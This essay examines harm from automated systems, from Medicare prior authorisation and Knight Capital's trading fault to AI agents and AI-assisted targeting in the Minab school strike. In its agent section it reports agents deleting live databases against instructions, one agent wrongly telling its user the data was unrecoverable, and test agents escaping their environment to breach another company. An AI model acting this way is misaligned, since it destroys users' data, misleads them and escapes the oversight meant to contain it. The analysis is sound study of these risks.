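The case for the programme is that human decisions about treatment are already flawed. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each procedure, so they earn more by treating more, and some of what they do is useless or harmful. A patient who avoids an unnecessary spinal injection also avoids its risks, so on this view a refusal can both protect the patient and save public money.

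Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University found that in WISeR's first six months, use of the services it targets fell by about 20% compared with other states, and use of steroid injections by about 15%. Use of services that did not need approval did not change significantly, so the new reviews probably caused the drop. But the data do not show whether the treatments patients missed were wasteful, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

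Whether the programme benefits society depends on what share of the treatments that patients missed were necessary. Suppose each treatment would have cost $2,000, and missing a necessary one does $10,000 of harm. The programme then benefits society if fewer than one in five were necessary, as would be the case at the 13% error rate from the 2022 sample. If the harm is $20,000, the limit falls to one in ten, and the programme does more harm than good at that error rate. Counting the risks of unnecessary treatments would raise the limit, and counting delays and paperwork would lower it. The contractor would earn the same fees in every case, apart from those it lost on appeal.

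Part of the financial argument rests on skin substitutes, which account for most of the spending on WISeR treatments and most of the growth in that spending. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that this growth came largely from rising prices, which prior authorisation does not directly affect. CMS also cut its payment rates for these products in 2026, so a fall in spending on them would not show that the reviews had worked.

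Sampling refusals worked well for Medicare Advantage but would miss some of the harm from WISeR. When a doctor stops offering a treatment because the approval process is too slow, there is no refusal to sample or appeal. To detect this harm, CMS would have to compare patients' pain, mobility and hospital visits in the six states with those elsewhere. If CMS judges the trial a success, the government can extend it to more treatments and more states.

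## Trading software and AI agents that act faster than people can intervene

Some software does damage within minutes, before the people responsible for it understand what is going wrong. By contrast, a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment usually has days or weeks to appeal.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. The program followed fixed rules and was not AI. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

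The program split each customer's order into smaller ones. Its code still contained a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When that feature was in use, a counter stopped it once it had traded enough shares to fill the order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so the feature had no way to detect that an order was complete. Knight did not retest the feature after the move.

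In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace the old feature and reused the switch that had once turned it on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled orders correctly, but on the eighth the switch activated the old feature. The fault turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second.

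While looking for the cause, Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running the old feature too.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old feature. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average and reached about $6.65 billion. At that rate, an enforced limit could have stopped the program about a second after it went wrong.

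Human mistakes caused the fault, but the loss still counts as harm from automation because no team of brokers could have made 4 million unwanted trades in 45 minutes. The SEC said the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Most of the cost fell on Knight. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that a group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy and that it later merged with Getco, another trading firm. In 37 stocks, Knight's orders made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

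### Traders who lost more, slowly

Individual traders have lost more money than Knight's software did, but they took years to do it.

| | Loss | Time before the firm stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Leeson, Barings (1995) | £827 million, about $1.3 billion | more than two years |
| Jérôme Kerviel, Société Générale (2008) | €4.9 billion, about $7.2 billion | more than two years |
| Knight Capital's software (2012) | $460 million | 45 minutes |

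Leeson and Kerviel hid unauthorised bets with false records. Leeson's losses destroyed Barings, a British bank more than 200 years old. The two men's employers had hundreds of working days to catch them, and Kerviel's employer, Société Générale, later found in its own inquiry that it had missed more than 70 alerts. So having time to intervene does not guarantee that anyone will. But Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, and at that rate would have matched Kerviel's loss in about 12 hours.

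These three cases show how bad a single failure can get, but they don't show how often people and software fail. According to the SEC, automated trading also gives investors faster trades and some lower costs.

### Automatic halts

If people are too slow to stop a faulty program, another program can do it. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but not for the program that failed. An SEC rule that took effect in July 2011 required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. In response, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider that the order program itself might malfunction. That October, another Knight system lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

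Exchanges can also halt trading. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, then began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading of a major futures contract. Exchanges now pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price moves too far too quickly, and they halt the whole market if prices fall by 7% in a day.

A trading halt triggered by price would probably not have stopped most of Knight's trading. The SEC mentions price moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks involved. A limit on Knight's positions would have worked sooner and let everyone else keep trading.

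Trading halts suit financial markets because a five-minute pause does little harm, but stopping is not always safe in other settings. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, a Waymo that stopped on a freeway led to a serious crash, and armies worry that pausing would give a faster enemy the advantage.

### AI agents with access to live systems

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task using tools, for example by running code, sending emails or changing a database. Many agents work on the live systems that customers depend on.

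In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit. He had told it repeatedly not to change anything without his permission, but on the ninth day it deleted the app's live database, which held the records of more than a thousand companies. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered, and he restored it by hand, according to Hirji (2026), in *Why AI doesn't create bad decisions, it just exposes them faster*. Hirji blames the agent's setup, because the agent had permanent access to the live database and nothing enforced Lemkin's instruction. Nothing enforced Knight's $2 million limit either.

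In April 2026, a similar accident hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jacobs describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found mismatched login credentials during a routine task. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that it wrongly treated as part of a test system. The deletion took nine seconds. The cloud provider, Railway, did not ask for confirmation, and it kept the newer backups on the same volume as the live data, so they were deleted too.

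PocketOS still had a three-month-old backup. Its founder, Jer Crane, spent hours helping the rental companies reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later. The rental companies still had to do emergency work because of a tool they had not chosen.

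In October 2026, an unsupervised AI agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

Other accidents don't involve deleting anything. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports two cases described by Leeron Walter of Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software. In less than six hours, an agent with a mistake in its instructions emailed over 18,000 customers of a large American retailer about nonexistent refunds and cancellations. At an electronics company, a similar mistake put a leading product on sale at 85% off for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it. Walter did not name either company.

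People also delete databases by accident. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab, working late to fix a fault, erased the wrong copy of its live database. Several backup methods were not working, and GitLab permanently lost about six hours of data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells security software, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker's involvement. The list does not show whether agents delete databases by accident more often than engineers do, because that comparison would require the number of tasks each carries out.

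The worst of these accidents was far smaller than the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which involved no AI agent. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had reached about 8.5 million computers. Each agent accident affected one company and its customers because the agent could reach only what its user's credentials allowed, whereas CrowdStrike could change millions of machines at once. An agent with that kind of access could do similar damage, and so could a fault in a model that runs millions of agents.

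Limiting an agent's credentials does not always confine it, either. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems, and that OpenAI detected this nearly a week later.

### How often the failures are serious

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, is one of the few to grade how bad AI mistakes are. It used tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, which took an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

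GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, won 39% of these comparisons. When experts rated the cases it lost, they most often judged its work usable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were "catastrophic", meaning that using the work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

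Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of the comparisons, these catastrophic failures made up at most 1.8% of all its attempts, or about one in 55. The experts did not rate the professionals' work for catastrophic mistakes, so the study has no human baseline for them. The experts also did not check the winning work for such mistakes.

The study's cost figures show how tempting it is to skip the checking:

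| How the task gets done | Average cost |
|---|---|
| A professional does it | $361 |
| GPT-5 does it, and a professional checks it and redoes poor work | about $307 |
| GPT-5 does it and nobody checks | less than $1 |

GPT-5 saves about 15% when its work is checked and more than 99% when it isn't, so skipping the check saves about $306 per task. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, but their figures can be used to estimate roughly when that cost would exceed the savings. If one result in 55 is catastrophic and checking would catch every one, a firm that pays for all the harm loses money by skipping the check once the average catastrophe costs more than about $17,000. For a firm that pays for only 30% of the harm, the threshold is about $56,000.

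GPT-5 is now several generations old, and agents have improved quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks agents completed on their own inside the company rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In November, the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest available. None met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

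These newer figures measure whether agents complete their tasks, not how much harm they do when they fail. An agent that stops halfway and reports that it is stuck does no harm. Failure is more dangerous when the work looks finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

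### What a 50% success rate leaves out

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, but it can't necessarily work alone safely for that long.

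According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Even so, models fail about half their attempts at tasks as long as their horizon, which matters to anyone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended.

To find a horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs each model on the same tasks. It fits a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of length t:

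chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two points on this curve for a model released in November 2025. The model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, which makes k about 0.58. It would therefore be expected to fail more than a quarter of the time on tasks that take a person one hour.

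Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds, though this is not a real measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the calculation shows that a long 50% horizon is weak evidence of reliable work.

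METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. If so, the 99% horizon would grow from seven seconds in late 2025 to an hour in 2028, after about nine doublings of 3.6 months each. Low reliability is therefore probably a temporary objection to using AI for many tasks.

Even a 99% horizon would not show that an agent is safe, because mistakes in METR's tasks rarely have serious consequences. METR lists this among the differences between its tasks and real work, as quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. An agent that breaks something in a test can often try again, whereas the PocketOS agent could not undo its deletion. If an agent does 1,000 tasks a day with 99.9% success, and one failure in ten destroys something valuable, it will cause a serious loss every ten days on average. A much less reliable agent may never cause one if it has no access to anything valuable.

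The measure also cannot show whether agents are more reliable than people, because METR calculates how long a task takes only from the people who completed it successfully, which leaves out human failures. A model's failures are spread unevenly across tasks. On tasks close to its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies of GPT-5 would not help with the tasks it always failed.

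METR's tasks also have results that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Automatic checks make it practical to leave an agent alone, so unattended use is riskiest for work that only a person can judge.

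### When the losses return to the adopter

Many of these accidents mainly hurt the firms that used the software. If Ben Garfinkel is right that unsafe technology deters its own users, we should expect such firms to correct their mistakes. Two companies that replaced customer service staff have at least partly corrected theirs.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled two thirds of the company's customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna expected this to add $40 million to its profit that year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

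Klarna did not publish what the lower quality had cost it. It kept the assistant, and by November 2025 it said the software was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million. Klarna was automating more work after its change of course than before, although the story is often cited as an example of automation failing.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 service jobs after introducing an automated voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not assessed its needs properly and let the 45 employees stay. It kept the voice system. It did not publish the savings it had expected or the cost of the reversal.

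The bank's own figure should have raised doubts. 2,000 calls a week divided among 45 employees is about 44 each, or nine per working day, far fewer than a full-time call centre worker normally handles.

Neither case involved physical danger. Customers complain about poor service at once, which makes it easy to notice, and they can also leave. Hirji reports that when Cursor's support bot invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, users began cancelling within hours. A firm can learn from many small losses like these. Knight had learned too little from its $7.5 million loss, though, and its next loss nearly bankrupted it.

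Even when the firm bears a loss, the person who made the decision may not. Entrepreneur reports that the Wharton School surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders about who should answer for a serious AI mistake. About a quarter each named the employee using the tool, that employee's manager, and the company's risk team. Around 10% named the company that sold the AI, and about as many were unsure.

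Because opinion is so divided, a manager who gets credit for the savings can reasonably expect someone else to be blamed for an accident. In the adoption condition, the manager's own share of the harm may be close to zero even when the firm pays for all of it. The firm could change this by deciding who is responsible before it gives an agent access to a live system.

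## The school strike in Minab and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The American military had classed the building as part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful armed force. The American military had prepared its target list with the Maven Smart System, a program that uses AI.

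American officers reviewed and approved the strike on the school, whereas the agent that erased PocketOS's data acted alone. If AI contributed to the strike, it must therefore have done so by affecting the officers' decisions.

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Most of what is publicly known about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose account appeared in the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

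### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stands on land that once belonged to the base. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016, according to NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

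An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note about them in a system that was not connected to the main database planners use for targeting. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An American official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is odd, because the commercial image from 2018 is older and clearly shows the playground. The officials may have had poorer images or failed to recognise what was in them.

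In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which planners hoped would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners had only days to assess them, according to The New Indian Express. The Guard's navy was a high priority, and the Minab site was recommended as a target for the first day.

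Commanders may also have ignored a warning. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a CNN report that the Pentagon's databases marked some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review. According to the report, senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school. This is compatible with what the official told AP, because a record can be marked as outdated without showing that the building is a school.

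The timing of the attack made the mistake deadlier. According to AP's reconstruction, bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 that morning, and the school phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 Iranian state media announced that all schools in the country were closing. The missiles hit Minab while pupils were still waiting to go home. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, none older than 13, 26 school staff and five parents. It thinks the full toll could be as high as 168.

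### A thousand targets and one specialist

After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent such mistakes. The teams mapped the civilians around a target, estimated who would be present and suggested less risky ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut them from about 200 people to fewer than 20. The team at Central Command, which ran the attack on Iran, shrank from ten people to one.

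No one on that team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg this was partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had left the team out of the planning. The officials were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

A rough calculation suggests the cuts mattered. If the team had five twelve-hour days to look at 1,000 targets, one specialist could spend less than four minutes on each, while ten could spend 36 minutes, long enough to look at a recent satellite image and search for the site online.

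The cuts also stopped work on the Pentagon's no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, according to Wes Bryant, a former official at the office responsible. But he told AP that staff already knew the list was out of date when he worked there, so keeping the office open might not have been enough.

Other people did review the target. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally all take part in the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps from gathering intelligence to launching a weapon. According to The New Indian Express, confidence that the site was military stayed high at every stage. If five reviewers each have a 50% chance of catching a false record and check independently, the record gets past all of them about 3% of the time. If all five rely on the same database entry, they are effectively one reviewer, and it gets past them 50% of the time.

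### What the UN mission found

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had not adequately verified the intelligence it relied on, which suggested that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The mission said this went beyond negligence because the United States had aimed at the building knowing there was a substantial risk that it was civilian.

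This is a finding of recklessness, not of intent to kill children. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as saying that civil society groups also considered verification failures, including outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation.

Bloomberg's account describes the site as a fixed target in a campaign against the Guard's navy and doesn't mention a commander. Both accounts could be true, but they point to different failures. Anyone could have corrected an old record in the seven years after the analyst's note, whereas planners have to verify a report of a commander's whereabouts shortly before the strike. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

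The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. But months later, President Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us." After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon admitted its mistake in less than a month.

### What Maven does and does not decide

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with programs that searched drone footage. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, has since grown into a much broader tool. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the system puts more than 150 sources of information, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, on one map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target. The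 system then compares the distance, fuel and time involved for each aircraft or missile that could hit the target. An officer can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

A language model (Anthropic's Claude at the time) lets the system summarise documents and answer questions. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can also have the system generate lists of targets and rank them by importance.

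Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says officers still make the final decision. Analysts are also supposed to check the AI's object labels, and no published evidence shows that AI independently chose to attack the school. But before the war with Iran, Maven had already cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. If officers approve the software's ranked list without time to examine it, its ranking in effect determines the targets.

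The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command staff also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data.

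If both sides are describing their views accurately, the staff may have skipped a check because they thought the software did it, while Palantir thought it was the staff's job. This differs from ordinary automation bias, in which people trust a program's wrong output, as when a radiologist accepts a wrong AI score. These officers trusted the software to do a check it may never have done.

Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. So an automatic check was feasible, but nobody had asked for one or built one before then.

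### Twenty people instead of two thousand

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to select targets with a team of about 20. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, this team matched the performance of the targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which used more than 2,000 people and was widely considered the most efficient in American history. The comparison covers speed and output, but it cannot show how many civilians each team would have killed by mistake, because no civilians are at risk in an exercise.

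Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps' analysts. These figures are old, and CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since the exercises.

An army may still prefer the less accurate system, because analysts have time to look at only a small part of what its drones and satellites record. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Suppose an army has pictures of 1,000 enemy vehicles, and its analysts have time for a tenth of them:

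| | Analysts | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles examined | 100 | 1,000 |
| Identified correctly | 84 | 600 |
| Identified wrongly | 16 | 400 |

The software finds seven times as many vehicles, which a commander will value. It also makes 25 times as many mistakes, and analysts who were already short of time have to remove them.

The Minab strike resulted from a wrong record about a fixed building, not from this kind of mistake. But the number of targets matters for errors in records too. CSIS estimates that the United States struck ten times as many targets on the first day as it could have before it had Maven. At the same error rate, that would mean ten times as many mistaken strikes, and the rate would have to fall by 90% to keep the number from rising.

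Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether they did. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. The White House said all of them were legitimate, which cannot be true if the school was among them. Even if 99.9% were legitimate, at least 13 would have been mistakes.

### Speed mattered more than money

Cost savings explain little of this. A Tomahawk costs about $2 million, so the strike on the school wasted about $4 million of missiles, leaving aside the people it killed. If checking every target prevented one such strike per 1,000 targets, the checks would save about $4,000 per target, far more than an hour of an analyst's pay. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) makes a similar point about Afghanistan, where misidentification caused half of the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians. Each of these mistakes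 used resources that the military could have spent on real targets.

Dismissing the specialists did not save much either. If each of the roughly 180 people cost $200,000 a year, the Pentagon saved $36 million a year, less than 2% of the $2.3 billion it has requested for Maven and a related program in 2027. Crootof links the cuts to Hegseth's mantra of "lethality, lethality, lethality".

Time was scarcer than money, because a surprise attack loses much of its value if the enemy has hours to hide its weapons and disperse its commanders. Cooper said AI helps American leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". An army that fears a faster enemy has a reason to skip checks even when they cost almost no money. The adoption condition captures this only if *b* includes military advantage as well as money.

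The harm fell almost entirely on people in Minab. Crootof notes that American law shields military contractors from product liability, and that neither American nor international law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm in war. So although the Pentagon paid for the wasted missiles and damaged its reputation, it may never pay the families anything. Palantir's main incentive is to win the next contract. That may be why it added the new check, though it has not explained its reasons.

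### Iran Air 655 and the Patriot missiles

People have also killed hundreds of civilians by misreading correct data. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from a nearby airport that the Iranian air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

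The US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. Crew members reported that it was descending towards them and sending a military one. The inquiry attributed these errors to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

Crootof describes the same event as a case of automation bias, in which Aegis labelled the airliner with a fighter's icon and the crew deferred to it. In both accounts, the ship had data that contradicted what the crew believed. In the Navy's version, the passengers would probably have survived if the crew had paid more attention to the computer. The displays made that harder because they did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare one altitude reading with the next.

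Fifteen years later, American soldiers in the Iraq war killed three airmen on their own side by trusting a computer that was wrong. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

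The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust it. That design suits an attack by many missiles at once, when people would react too slowly. In 2003 the batteries faced only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while the coalition's aircraft made about 41,000 flights. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate could produce more than one fatal mistake.

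The Vincennes killed about a hundred times as many people as the Patriots, mostly because it hit a full airliner instead of two small jets. The Patriot fault was present in every battery, so it could cause repeated shootdowns, and it would have killed hundreds if one of the aircraft had been an airliner. Neither case shows how often such errors occur.

The Vincennes crew should have relied more on the computer's readings, and the Patriot crews less on their system's classification. A general rule to trust people, or to trust machines, would therefore have prevented only one kind of mistake. In the Minab strike, relying more on the main database would not have helped, because the correct information was in another system. But officers had days to look for it, whereas the crews in 1988 and 2003 had minutes or less.

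### Would people have hit the school without AI?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials blame the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. The former officials say AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can compare old satellite images with new ones and take in far more public information. A simple internet search might have revealed the school, since even Iranian business listings included it. Officials told the New York Times in March that the strike was probably "human error in wartime", months before Bloomberg reported that some staff had relied too much on Maven.

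American forces have made similar mistakes without such software. In May 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The US government said that the CIA had confused the embassy with a nearby Yugoslav arms agency, and that the databases that should have revealed the mistake did not contain the embassy's new location. In 2015 an American strike on a hospital in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people.

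To attribute the deaths in Minab to AI, one has to show that there would have been fewer if people had done Maven's work. Most of the failures would probably have happened anyway:

| Failure | Without Maven |
|---|---|
| Nobody put the 2019 note into the main database | The same |
| No civilian-protection specialist reviewed the site | The same |
| Commanders approved records marked as outdated | Probably the same, if they were in as much of a hurry |
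| Staff expected the software to catch old data | Would not have happened |
| Planners prepared more than 1,000 targets in days | Fewer targets, or a much larger staff |

People working through the same list with the same database and deadline would probably have approved the school as a target too. The misplaced trust in Maven matters only if someone would otherwise have rechecked the target, and no published account shows that anyone would have.

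The size of the list is a stronger reason to hold the software partly responsible. If the United States could have struck only 100 targets on the first day, planners would have had to drop nine in ten from the list. The Minab site might still have been included, because the Guard's navy was a priority. If it had been dropped, the children would probably have lived even if the missiles came a day later, because Iran had closed its schools by then. Maven's speed could therefore have caused most of the deaths even if it had nothing to do with the false record.

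A large staff can prepare a long target list without AI, as American planners did before invading Iraq in 2003. But those planners had months, and with more people looking at each target, someone might have noticed a playground.

The published evidence therefore points mainly to human failures, with a possible contribution from the speed that Maven allowed. To settle this, outsiders would need to know where the Minab site ranked on the target list and whether anyone skipped a check because they expected Maven to do it. The Pentagon's investigators have probably established at least the ranking. Hegseth has said their report will come out "when the appropriate time is right".

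## Whether AI could cause larger disasters than people have

People acting without any AI have killed tens of millions. The 737 MAX's software, which was not AI, caused crashes that killed 346 people. AI may have contributed to more than 150 deaths in the strike on the school in Minab, and to many more in Gaza. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that an Israeli army program called Lavender marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds approving each one. The army denied that software chose its targets, and nobody has established how many of the dead would have lived if people had drawn up the lists.

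### The human record

| Disaster | Estimated deaths | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 60 to 85 million | six years |
| Chinese famine, 1959–61 | 15 to 55 million | three years |
| First World War | 15 to 22 million | four years |
| Banqiao dam collapse, China, 1975 | 26,000 to 230,000 | one night, then weeks of hunger and disease |
| Bhopal gas leak, India, 1984 | 3,800 to 22,000 | one night, then years of illness |

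The ranges are wide because many of these deaths went unrecorded. For the famine, the journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million deaths in *Tombstone*, and the historian Frank Dikötter estimated at least 45 million in *Mao's Great Famine*. For Banqiao, the lower figure is the official count of people who drowned, and the higher is an estimate Human Rights Watch cited in 1995. For Bhopal, the state government confirmed about 3,800 deaths, while Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that the gas had killed more than 7,000 people within days and another 15,000 over the following twenty years.

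People can make the same mistake in many places at once without sharing software. Local officials across China exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and the government used those reports to decide how much grain to take from the villages. It exported more than 4 million tonnes in 1959 while farmers starved.

AI's much smaller toll is weak evidence about its risk of causing an extreme disaster, because AI has had little time to cause one. Since 1900, at least three man-made disasters have killed more than ten million people each, or about one every 40 years. If AI caused such disasters equally often, there would be a 79% chance of seeing none in its first ten years of wide use.

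### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Nuclear war could exceed every disaster in the table, and on at least two occasions computers reported that one had begun.

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a massive Soviet missile attack got into the live American warning system. Screens at the air defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and the bomber command showed the attack as real. Fighters took off, and missile crews went on higher alert. But officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected a real attack, found that they showed nothing, and dismissed the alarm within minutes.

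On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He did not trust the new system, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. The system had misread sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

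In both cases people had evidence that did not come through the faulty system. The MAX's software had no such evidence when it relied on a single sensor. If satellites and radar each gave one ten-minute false alarm a year, for unrelated reasons, the two alarms would overlap only about once in 26,000 years. A single AI that combined both feeds into one assessment could lose this protection, because one fault in the AI could make the feeds seem to agree.

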